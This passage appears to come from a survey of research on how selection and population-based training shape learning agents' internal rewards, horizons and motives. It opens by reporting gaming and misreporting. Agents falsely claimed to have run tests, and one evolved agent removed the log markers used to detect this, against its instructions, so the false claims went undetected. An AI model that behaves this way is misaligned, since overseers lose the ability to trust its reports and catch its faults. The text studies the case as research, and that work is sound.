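Some agents in the project claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers tried to select against this by scoring agents on it, using log markers that showed when an agent had really used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The false claims continued, but the scoring method could no longer detect them.

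This comes closer to breaking a rule in pursuit of a goal, since the agent's language model could read the instruction. It is still a single case, and it says little about what selection does to motives. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, while evolution changed the tools and procedures around it, such as how the agent views files or compares several attempted solutions. The rising scores measure skill. (Other researchers mutate the written instructions that a language model receives, which can change an agent's stated aims as well.)

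### Creatures that inherit what to like

To find out which drives evolve, researchers have to let agents inherit something that functions as a drive. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes research that used evolutionary algorithms to study how learning and evolution interact. The classic demonstration is *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991).

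Simulated creatures lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to climb. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The action network chose its moves and changed during its life. The evaluation network rated how good its present situation was and stayed fixed from birth. Learning made a move more likely in future if the rating rose after it and less likely if the rating fell, so the evaluation network supplied the internal reward. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and those that starved or met a carnivore did not, without anyone calculating a fitness score.

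Ackley and Littman compared this combination with evolution alone, learning alone, creatures with fixed random networks, and creatures that moved at random. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest before dying out. More surprisingly, populations with learning alone outlasted those with evolution alone, probably because good evaluations are simpler than good behavior. A network that rates nearness to plants highly can teach a creature to approach them from any direction, whereas an inherited policy must encode each of those moves separately.

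Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run for millions of time steps and examined which genes selection was preserving. Early on, selection preserved evaluations that favored plants, and creatures learned to approach food. Later, creatures approached food from birth, so the evaluations mattered less. Creatures also avoided carnivores from birth, but their inherited evaluations of carnivores decayed until they would have reinforced the wrong behavior. Ackley and Littman concluded that the good action network had shielded the bad evaluation network from selection.

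This is a rare case where researchers examined inherited drives directly, and it shows that behavior can be misleading evidence of them. An observer would have seen the creatures flee from carnivores and inferred a strong aversion, but the evaluation network contained none. Selection acts on a drive only to the extent that the drive changes what an agent does.

How quickly such a gap can develop depends partly on whether offspring inherit what their parents learned. In Ackley and Littman's world, they did not. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) describes robots that can evolve with or without this inheritance. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compares regimes, including one in which offspring receive an average of their two parents' trained weights. When offspring inherit trained weights, a behavior can spread even if the drive that led agents to learn it has disappeared.

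### The best reward for a given fitness

Ackley and Littman watched drives evolve but had no theory of which drives should evolve. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this question as the optimal reward problem. Given a particular learning agent, a set of environments in which it might live, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life, this is the problem of finding the internal reward r that would lead the agent to the highest fitness.

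r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

Here h is the complete history of one life, in which the agent starts out ignorant in a randomly chosen environment and learns from r. To evaluate each candidate reward, the researchers simulate many such lives and average the resulting fitness.

The candidate rewards always include one that the agent receives exactly when its fitness rises, so the best candidate can never do worse than this fitness reward. If competition favored agents that care only about fitness, we might expect the fitness reward to be the best one.

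### Hungry and thirsty

The hungry-thirsty experiment in the same paper tests this. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change from one life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at every step.

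An agent that understood all this would need only one goal. It would drink because drinking makes eating possible. These agents, however, start with no such understanding, and learn by trial and error with a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and after every step moves the estimate toward

reward + 0.99 × (the highest Q in the next situation)

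Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is nearly all the time, the best reward function gives it 0.04 less per step if it is also thirsty, although fitness gives no credit for avoiding thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way. In the rare steps when the agent has just eaten, it gets more reward if it is thirsty, but the researchers set these steps aside.

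The advantage comes from faster learning. Q-learning passes information backward one step at a time. After an agent's first meal, only the estimate for eating at that spot improves. The next time it approaches the food, the estimate for the step before improves, and so on. If the water is ten steps from the food, the agent needs roughly ten successful trips before drinking seems any better than wandering. Such trips are rare, because an agent that drinks and then walks ten steps has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of arriving without being thirsty again. With the thirst penalty, drinking brings an immediate benefit, so the agent can learn to drink before it has connected water with food.

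Fitness peaks when the thirst penalty is 0.04 per step and falls steeply on both sides. One drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, so at this penalty a drink is worth about 0.4 to the agent, slightly less than the roughly 0.5 it gains from a meal. With larger penalties, agents spend far more of their lives free of thirst but eat too rarely. Selection on fitness would thus favor a second drive but keep its strength within a narrow range.

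The best reward also encourages exploration, apart from creating any drive for food or water. The agent's estimates of each action's value start near zero, so when hunger brings a small negative reward, every action it tries looks worse than those it hasn't tried, and it keeps exploring. Rewards that were positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise did very badly, probably because they lacked this effect.

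### Play and curiosity

The same paper describes a second experiment, in which food is inside two boxes. An agent has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does during that time can raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalized a hungry agent less when it had just opened a box (−0.01) than when it had not (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and had already learned how to do it when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point, and mostly ended up waiting beside a single box.

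In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) found a far larger effect in a foraging task. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It can't see the worm until it reaches the same square, and after each meal a new worm appears in another corridor. The bird plans with a model learned from experience, but the model's predictions depend only on what the bird can currently observe, which leaves out relevant information. It therefore predicts food where the bird found some before.

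The candidate rewards combined eating with a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.99 after 100 steps. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate about 409 worms, compared with about 61 for birds that moved at random. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms because they usually got stuck returning to places where they expected food.

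In this task, the agent that pursued exactly what selection scores did worse than an agent with no goal. Evolution that copied the birds according to how many worms they ate would quickly eliminate the first agent.

### When the limits shrink

The extra drives help because the agents are limited. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by changing how far ahead the bird could plan, in a version of the task where it can see the worm. If the worm is more than three steps away, a bird that plans three steps ahead finds no reward in any direction, so it moves at random. A novelty bonus makes it explore systematically until the worm comes within its planning range.

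At a planning depth of zero, the bird acts randomly whatever its reward, so the bonus makes no difference. At intermediate depths the bonus helps a lot, sometimes as much as two additional steps of planning. This world never requires a plan longer than eight steps, so from depth eight on, the bird rewarded only for worms behaves optimally, and no other reward can improve on it.

Better memory can replace the drive too. When the worm is hidden, a bird that remembers which corridors it has checked eats about 1.5 times as many worms as the forgetful bird with the best novelty bonus. It still explores, but as a way to find food.

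Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of giving an agent goals other than the designer's shrinks as the agent becomes less limited. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels went further, arguing that an agent that fully understands how the world works does strictly better with the single goal of maximizing its descendants than if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex. Singh and colleagues quote this argument in their 2010 paper.

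If extra drives merely stop helping, selection doesn't remove them, and they may persist or drift like the evaluations of Ackley and Littman's creatures. If they cause mistakes that lower fitness, selection works against them. For example, an agent that knows exactly when to leave for the food, but still dislikes thirst for its own sake, may stay too long at the water. The more often this happens, the more strongly selection acts against the drive.

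This is probably the best support that evolutionary computation offers for the selection argument, but only for agents of limited ability. These agents do better with several drives, while an agent able to work out every consequence for itself needs only one. Real agents may stay limited for a long time, particularly when their environment contains equally capable rivals, whose behavior is hard to predict. But the same reasoning could apply to good conduct. If keeping promises usually benefits a limited agent, it may do better by valuing promise-keeping directly than by calculating each case, though that advantage would shrink as its calculations improved.

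None of these experiments tested that possibility, because the agents had no promises or rules to break. Singh and colleagues could read the agents' drives from the winning reward, but they had chosen which drives were available, and they tested candidate rewards one at a time instead of letting agents with different rewards compete. Later work let rewards evolve among agents that played against one another in the video game Capture the Flag.

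Having several drives does not make the agents inconsistent, because each winning reward combines the drives into a single number, like the utility function with many terms described earlier. The experiments found several drives where the selection argument would predict one, but nobody tested whether the agents' choices would form a cycle when they were offered a series of trades.

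## Population-based training in which the agents' rewards evolve

Population-based training (PBT) can search for good internal rewards while agents learn and compete with one another. In its best-known application, agents played the video game Capture the Flag. Each agent inherited its skills along with a set of numbers that determined how much reward it got from each of thirteen kinds of event. The researchers could read these numbers throughout training, so they could see how selection for winning affected the agents' internal rewards.

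### How the algorithm works

A training run depends on settings that somebody has to choose in advance, such as the learning rate, which fixes how far each batch of experience changes the network. A bad choice can waste weeks of computing, and the best value often changes as training goes on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed training many networks side by side and letting the successful ones spread. Each member of the population has its own weights and its own settings, and goes through a loop:

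1. Train. The member learns in the ordinary way, under its current settings.
2. Evaluate. A program scores it on the outcome the researchers care about.
3. Copy. Once the member has trained long enough since its last change, the program compares it with the others. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% throws away its weights and settings and takes those of a random member of the top 20%.
4. Perturb. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and the loop starts again.

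Copies therefore inherit everything the original has learned, unlike the offspring in Ackley and Littman's grid world. The fitness in step 2 can differ from the reward in step 1, though the two should be correlated.

A toy example in the same paper shows the benefit of this separation. Two learners each control a pair of numbers, x and y, scored by 1.2 − (x² + y²), which is highest when both numbers are zero. Neither learner has access to this formula. One learner's training signal only shrinks x, and the other's only shrinks y. Both start at x = y = 0.9. If they train separately, each brings one number to zero and gets stuck at a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Under PBT, the learner with the lower score copies the other's x and y after every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of learning. Both then reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, because a learner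 that can only shrink y now starts from an x that is already small.

On real tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of networks trained independently under random settings. PBT raised the average score on fifteen three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks from 93% to 106% of human level, and on four Atari games from 147% to 181%. On a set of StarCraft II exercises the gain was small, from 36% to 39%. They describe the method as greedy: it copies whichever members look best at the moment, so a slow starter that would have won in the end may disappear. Populations of ten or fewer sometimes did worse for this reason, while twenty to forty members were usually enough. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of weak agents is a remedy for the same problem.)

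### From game agents to language models

PBT began as a tuning tool, and Li, Dalibard and colleagues soon developed it into a general system, which they used to train a speech synthesizer (*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, 2019). But researchers have made little use of it in the reinforcement learning that turns a raw language model into a reasoner or an agent, according to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026).

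In their own experiment, Xu and colleagues trained eight copies of a small language model on logic puzzles, with a program that checked the answers. With carefully tuned starting settings, the population's average accuracy was 77.6%, against 75.4% for eight independent runs with the same amount of computing. With poor starting settings, the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed, ending at 40.9%, while PBT reached 76.4%. The population with poor settings still reached 70.1% without mutation, so most of the gain over independent runs came from replacing failing networks with copies of better ones.

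Other recent work also suggests that the inherited weights matter at least as much as the inherited settings. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) took the best schedules of settings that a PBT variant had found and replayed them on fresh networks. This worked well for image classification and less well for reinforcement learning, where the paper suggests treating PBT as a way of training weights. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models PBT mathematically as continuous learning interrupted by jumps. In this model, a member's chance of being copied is proportional to e raised to the power of its fitness, so one extra point of fitness makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) replaces network weights with game-playing programs written by a language model. A new program joins the pool if it wins 60% of its games against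 the programs already there.

Copying a whole winning network spreads all of its behaviors, including correlated traits, which had nothing to do with the win. A behavior's spread is therefore weak evidence that selection favored it, so it is harder to infer the surviving agents' motives.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores by touching the opponents' flag to pick it up, carrying it home and touching its own team's flag, which must be at the base. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

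In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained thirty agents to play this game in teams of two on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only the pixels on its own screen. For each game, the matchmaking program picked one agent and then three others of roughly similar strength, so an agent's teammates kept changing. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

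A game's result comes only after five minutes and 4,500 actions, so it is a poor signal to learn from. The designers therefore defined thirteen events that could carry reward. Eight are good for the agent's team: the agent or its teammate picks up, returns or captures a flag, or the agent tags an opponent with or without one. Five are bad: the agent is tagged, with or without a flag, or the opponents pick up, return or capture one. Each agent had its own weight for each event, with a starting size drawn at random between 0.1 and 10.

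Training then had two objectives, one inside the other. Write ρₜ for the event at step t, if there is one, and w(ρₜ) for the agent's weight on it. The inner objective, which each agent pursued through reinforcement learning, was

average over games of w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …

The outer objective, which PBT pursued by choosing among the weights w and the learning settings, was

the probability that the agent's team wins, given the policy that learning from w produces

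The outer search regularly paired agents and used their past results to estimate which would win if two copies of one played two copies of the other. If one agent came out far enough behind, it copied the better agent's network, event weights and settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. After that, the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

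The discount factor γ stayed at 0.99 throughout, which gave each agent a horizon of about 100 steps. Agents acted fifteen times a second, so this was just under seven seconds. A reward one minute away counted for about 1/8,500 of an immediate one. Selection was based on the results of whole games, so it could favor habits whose benefits came after the learner's horizon. A different experiment tested this possibility directly.

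### What the baselines isolate

An agent that played only against itself and was rewarded only for winning learned nothing. This was the agent whose internal reward matched the outer objective exactly. Its horizon was seven seconds, so it had almost no way to connect its actions with a result minutes later. Similarly, the simulated bird that was rewarded only for worms caught about one.

The same agent learned when its reward came from the game's standard points, which are 6 for capturing a flag, 5 if a teammate does so, 2 for tagging a flag carrier, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging anyone else. But its skill leveled off below that of strong human players. The full agents, which had evolved reward weights and a network that worked at two speeds, became much better than those players. In a tournament on new maps, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags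 per game than teams of two humans. After twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won only 25% of their games against the agents. On one fixed map, they found a reliable way to win by studying the agents' usual routes and avoiding them.

The best way to judge what evolving the rewards contributed is to compare two groups of agents that both used PBT and the simpler network, one with standard points and the other with evolved weights. Jaderberg and colleagues tested both groups, without further training, on a version of the game with no opponents. Pairs with evolved weights captured 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for pairs with standard points.

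Even this comparison changes both which events carry a reward or penalty and whether those values evolve. The standard points give nothing for seven of the thirteen events and include no penalties, whereas every evolving agent started with a reward or penalty for all thirteen. The study did not include agents with fixed rewards and penalties for all thirteen events, which might have done nearly as well.

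### Which drives gained weight

The paper tracks three of the thirteen reward weights during training. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag both doubled. Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammate, but they later mostly stopped. Toward the end, they spent more time defending their own base, as one would expect from the growing penalty.

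It is unclear whether selection favored these changes. Four upward mutations are enough to double a weight, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. With 1,000 games between changes, an agent could go through at most about 450 rounds of copying, in which each weight would mutate about 22 times. If ups and downs are equally likely, a weight that mutates 22 times has about a one in seven chance of at least doubling. One or two of the thirteen weights would then double even if none of them affected who won. A neutral control or several repetitions of the whole run could have settled this, but the study reports neither for the weights.

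The way the weights mutated also limits what we can infer from them about single-mindedness. Each mutation multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, which can never make it zero or change its sign, so every agent kept all thirteen drives throughout, with the signs the designers had given them. Selection could have made twelve of them negligible, but a weight needs about ten net downward mutations to shrink to a tenth of its size. Only very strong selection could have effectively reduced the thirteen drives to one within the run.

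This study shows that a population selected for a single outcome can become very strong while its members learn from a weighted set of substitutes for that outcome, as the optimal reward problem suggests for limited learners. It does not prove that competition preserves mixed motives. The game also could not reveal relentlessness. All thirteen events concerned winning or losing, no rule of conduct stood in the way of victory, and an agent could not be too ruthless because its opponents just reappeared at base.

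Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the population diverse is difficult and that population-based training is greedy. These weaknesses matter here because if thirty agents soon descend from a few early winners and share their weights, agents with very different mixtures of drives may never be properly tested.

### Horizons in simulated soccer

A follow-up study let the horizon itself evolve. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator. A match lasted up to 45 seconds and ended with the first goal. Agents received reward for scoring, for moving toward the ball, and for making the ball move toward the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. Each of these four had its own weight α and, in one version, its own discount factor γ. The internal reward that an agent tried to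 maximize was then

the sum over the four rewards of α × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the amounts of that reward at successive steps. Selection again depended only on match results. The program compared an agent with a random other member of the population, and if its expected win rate was below 47%, it copied the other's network and, for each setting separately, either took over the other's value or kept its own.

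In populations where all rewards shared one discount factor, that factor rose during training, so horizons grew longer. When each reward had its own discount factor, the horizon lengthened for scoring, conceding and moving the ball toward the goal, but shortened for running toward the ball once the agents had learned to move properly. This is the most direct evidence so far that selection for winning can lengthen an agent's horizon, though only for some of its rewards.

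The weights on the rewards also changed. The reward for chasing the ball quickly lost importance. The penalty for conceding shrank toward zero early on and grew again near the end, which Liu and colleagues interpret as agents learning to attack first and defend later. Consistent with this, early agents crowded around the ball, while later ones spread out and passed. In a test scene where a teammate stood free on one side, an early agent completed at most 31 passes in 100 attempts and a late one at least 56.

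Capture the Flag showed a similar pattern. In both games, an easy early reward (touching the flag, chasing the ball) lost weight as the agents improved, and the penalty for conceding gained weight late in training. Chance is a less convincing explanation when two separate populations playing different games change in the same way, so this gives the selection argument some support. As agents became more capable, selection moved their internal rewards closer to the outcome used to select them, much as Sorg and colleagues' conjecture would predict. But the results fit the conjecture only loosely, since the reward for tagging opponents also doubled, and tagging an opponent is no closer to victory than picking up the flag.

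### Two horizons in one agent

Separate discount factors can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time, which the soccer study does not discuss. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9 for chasing the ball and γ = 0.99 for scoring. At some point it can either run to the ball for an immediate reward of 3, or hold its position and earn 2 for a goal ten steps later. At that point the goal is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or 1.81, so the agent runs to the ball. Twenty steps earlier, the run is worth 3 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.36, and the goal 2 × 0.99³⁰, or 1.48, so the agent prefers the goal. The agent therefore plans to hold its position but later abandons the plan, even though it has learned nothing new.

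This can't happen with a single discount factor, because waiting shrinks both values in the same proportion. A trader could run a money pump on an agent with two discount factors, charging it a fee for a device that forces it to stay in position and later another fee to remove the device.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has checked whether the trained soccer agents reverse their choices in this way. Still, selection moved the four discount factors apart, in the direction that makes such reversals possible, when it could have kept them close together. The version with separate factors also learned faster, and in a tournament among the trained teams, the team with separate factors and memory throughout its network had the highest rating. Against a set of outside opponents, that team eventually fell behind a version with one shared factor. Soccer opponents can't exploit the inconsistency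 by selling the agents commitment devices, so it did the agents little or no harm, and there was little or no selection pressure to remove it.

### Evolving a concern for others

In both games so far, the evolved drives served the agent's own team. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used fifty agents and two five-player games to test whether selection could also produce drives that disadvantage the individual and benefit everybody else.

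In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so players who pick them all at once stop them from growing back for the whole group. Players can also fine one another, which slightly lowers their own score.

Each agent's internal reward was its own points plus the output of a tiny neural network, the reward network, whose input was a running record of the points every player had recently earned. Depending on its weights, this network could reward an agent for other players' success, penalize it or do neither. Mutation changed a weight by adding or subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying it, so weights could reach zero and change sign. An agent could therefore lose an incentive or acquire the opposite one, which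 the Capture the Flag agents could not.

The researchers varied how they grouped agents and whether agents shared a reward network. Under random matching, any five agents could play together. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been, measured, for example, by time spent cleaning, and grouped those ranked next to each other. In the individual version, each agent had its own reward network, which spread according to that agent's points. In the shared version, all five players in a game used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population, and it spread according to the group's total points. The policies still spread according to individual points.

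| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points for the group | About 400 points |
| None | Assortative | No improvement | No improvement |
| Individual | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Individual | Assortative | High | High |
| Shared, scored on the group's total | Random | High | High |

A simple calculation shows why the individual networks failed under random matching. Suppose one player's cleaning produces 20 extra apples, shared equally among all five players, but the cleaner forgoes 10 apples it could have picked. The cleaner then has a net loss of 6 apples, while each of the others gains 4. If individual points determine who gets copied, a drive to clean dies out, even though the group gains 10 apples. If cleaners meet only cleaners, each receives 4 apples from each of the five players' cleaning and forgoes 10,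 for a net gain of 10, while groups without cleaners gain nothing. If selection scores the reward network by the group's total, one player's cleaning raises the network's score by 10.

Matching cooperators with one another was not enough without a reward network, because the agents then had no inherited drive for selection to strengthen. The drives that evolved under the right conditions differed between the games. Wang and colleagues concluded from the shared networks that in Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, the two parts of the network evolved large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to keep one another from picking too much.

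This experiment gives better evidence on mixed motives than Capture the Flag does, because selection could have removed the second drive but kept it under some conditions. Those conditions are demanding, though, since assortative matching relied on a ranking that no agent could fake, and every agent had perfect information about everyone else's points. In the shared version, the players had a common reward and selection scored that reward by the group's result, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A market that rewards each company for its own profit looks more like the individual version with random matching, where concern for others brought little or no benefit. Customers who seek out honest suppliers would bring it closer to assortative matching, as long as they can tell which suppliers are honest.

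### Selecting for breadth

Each of these studies scored agents on one game. XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world at DeepMind, contains an enormous number of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) gave each player a written goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or staying out of an opponent's sight. At every step, a player earned a reward of 1 if its goal was met and 0 otherwise.

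An average over all games would have hidden total failures in some of them, so the researchers sorted each agent's scores from lowest to highest and recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent ranked above another only if it scored at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more. An agent that plays 40% of the games perfectly and scores zero in the rest has a zero at all 51 percentiles, so it ranks below an agent that scores a little in every game. PBT used these percentiles to adjust which tasks the agents trained on.

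The final agents earned some reward in every test game that humans could solve, including versions of hide and seek and Capture the Flag that they had never practiced. They had no lasting goal, because each received its current goal as part of its input and acted on that. Stooke and colleagues built this arrangement into the network; selection did not produce it. The network has a component that compares the possible ways of satisfying the goal and concentrates on the most promising one.

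Selection for breadth works against an agent that pursues the same goal whatever the task, since that agent would score nothing in most games. But such selection doesn't reward restraint. Only the assigned goal earned points within a game, so an agent lost nothing by knocking everything else aside to reach it.

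## An experiment in which selection made short-sighted learners act for the future

The Capture the Flag study left open whether selection favors habits that pay off only after the learner's own horizon ends. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built simple games to test this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their learners considered only the present step, so ordinary learning gave them no reason to sacrifice now for a later gain.

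The "auto-induced distributional shift" in the title is a change that a program causes in its own inputs. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts readers' clicks. The company presumably wants the recommender to raise its score only by making better predictions, but the recommender can also do so by changing its audience until their clicks are easier to predict.

### Incentives that a learner doesn't act on

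Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behavior in question would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. ("Hidden" has nothing to do with deception here. It only means that the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist.)

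If some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. A training method that looks only at the error of the current prediction may hide this incentive, and selecting recommenders by their accuracy may reveal it. If a recommender doesn't drive readers away, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may be unable to work out which articles drive which readers away. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers designed two "unit tests" so easy that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it.

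### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the first of these games, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 1/2 more reward on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one. But cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. With a discount factor γ, an agent that cooperates gives up 1/2 now for a later gain worth γ, so cooperating is worthwhile if γ is above 1/2. The learners in this experiment had γ = 0, so they should have defected.

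Each agent's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The agent had no memory and could not observe its previous move. It learned by REINFORCE, the basic method that Brennan and colleagues also used. In some runs the researchers added PBT, which tuned only the learning rate. An agent's fitness was its reward on the last step before each round of selection. Neither the learning method nor the fitness score added up rewards over time.

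The agents often settled on cooperation with PBT but almost never without it. Cooperation was more common when the population was larger (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 agents) and when the interval between rounds of selection was shorter. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy. Shorter intervals mean more rounds of selection and less time between them for learning to push the agents back toward defection.

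### Why selection favored cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that selection takes a longer period into account than learning does. Suppose PBT selects after every second step, based on the reward from that step, and nothing else changes the agents. A single cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, because it defected just before, and 0 on its second. The defectors earn −1/2 on the second step, so PBT copies the cooperator. A single defector among cooperators earns 1/2 on its first step but −1/2 on its second, so PBT eliminates it.

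This can't explain why PBT also produced cooperation when it selected after every step. The second mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. Policies usually change little from one step to the next, so an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit.

The paper illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate and do no learning of their own. Agent A switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over agent B. On the next step, B defects and earns 1/2 because the previous move in its own game was to cooperate, but A has already defected once and gets −1/2. PBT copies B over A, which changes nothing because both defect. If we continue the example, A and B both get −1/2 on the third step, while the three remaining cooperators get 0. PBT now copies cooperators over the defectors, and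 no defectors remain after the fifth step.

The example shows how cooperation can survive when it is already common. A lone cooperator among defectors gets −1, the lowest reward in the game, so if PBT selects after every step, it overwrites the cooperator immediately. In the experiment, the agents started with random policies that cooperated about half the time on average.

### Separating the two mechanisms

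To test the first mechanism alone, the researchers replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. A longer time horizon is therefore enough to produce cooperation, even without copying.

The test of the second mechanism used Q-learning, the method of the hungry-thirsty agents, with γ = 0 and no outer process. Each estimate is then the average reward that a move has brought, and the agent picks the move with the higher average, except in 10% of steps, when it picks at random. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But because the agent tends to repeat itself, most of its cooperation comes right after cooperation, when the reward is 0, and most of its defection comes right after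 defection, when the reward is −1/2.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, typically in 80 to 90% of steps. Its averages for cooperating and defecting stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. When the average for defecting rose above the one for cooperating, the agent began to defect, and the resulting penalties soon lowered the defecting average again. This balance still held after 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had to contrive the start by giving the agent one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without this, the agent always learned to defect.

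Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, have since found the same kind of balance mathematically in a game between two Q-learners. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The balance exists if the share of random moves is below

1 − √(c/b)

and the learners reach it if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. In the game against one's own past, cooperating costs 1/2 and later brings 1. If the formula carries over, the limit would be about 29%, well above the 10% that Krueger and colleagues used. Geng and colleagues regard this cooperation as a product of too little exploration and biased estimates, since defection remains the better move for each player.

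An agent with γ = 0 can thus act for the future without any selection if its learning method confuses correlation with cause. Such confusion in the learners doesn't explain the cooperation in the PBT experiment, because REINFORCE alone led them to defect, and they cooperated because PBT was added.

### Frequent selection can also be short-sighted

Frequent selection can favour cooperation in this game because cooperating brings a benefit after only one step, which is soon enough to count even when the interval between selections is very short. Frequent selection can have the opposite effect when benefits take much longer to appear. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in simulated control tasks. Lowering the learning rate, for example, often improves an agent's score at once but makes it less likely to find a better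 solution later. With frequent selection, agents with low learning rates replaced the others, and the population got stuck. Over long runs, PBT could do worse than a random search over settings. To prevent this, the researchers divided 32 agents into four groups, with selection in the slowest group happening one-fiftieth as often as in the fastest, and let successful agents move between groups.

The outcome also depends on what the outer process scores. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022), an outer process adjusted an agent's discount factor by gradient steps instead of by copying. It scored the agent using value estimates made with the agent's own discount factor, which biased the process toward short-sighted policies, and the agent failed a task that required patience. When the outer process used separate estimates with a longer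 horizon, the discount factor rose and the agent solved the task.

### Predicting two numbers

The second unit test uses prediction instead of moves and rewards. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the present loss. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present loss and removes the first number's variance from the next step's loss, so it lowers the total over the two steps whenever that variance is above 0.25.

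Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent kept their predictions near zero. When the researchers added PBT with large populations, the predictions often rose above 0.5, sacrificing immediate accuracy for an easier problem later. So selection can have this effect even on a program that only makes predictions, which most people would not consider an agent.

### A simulated news site

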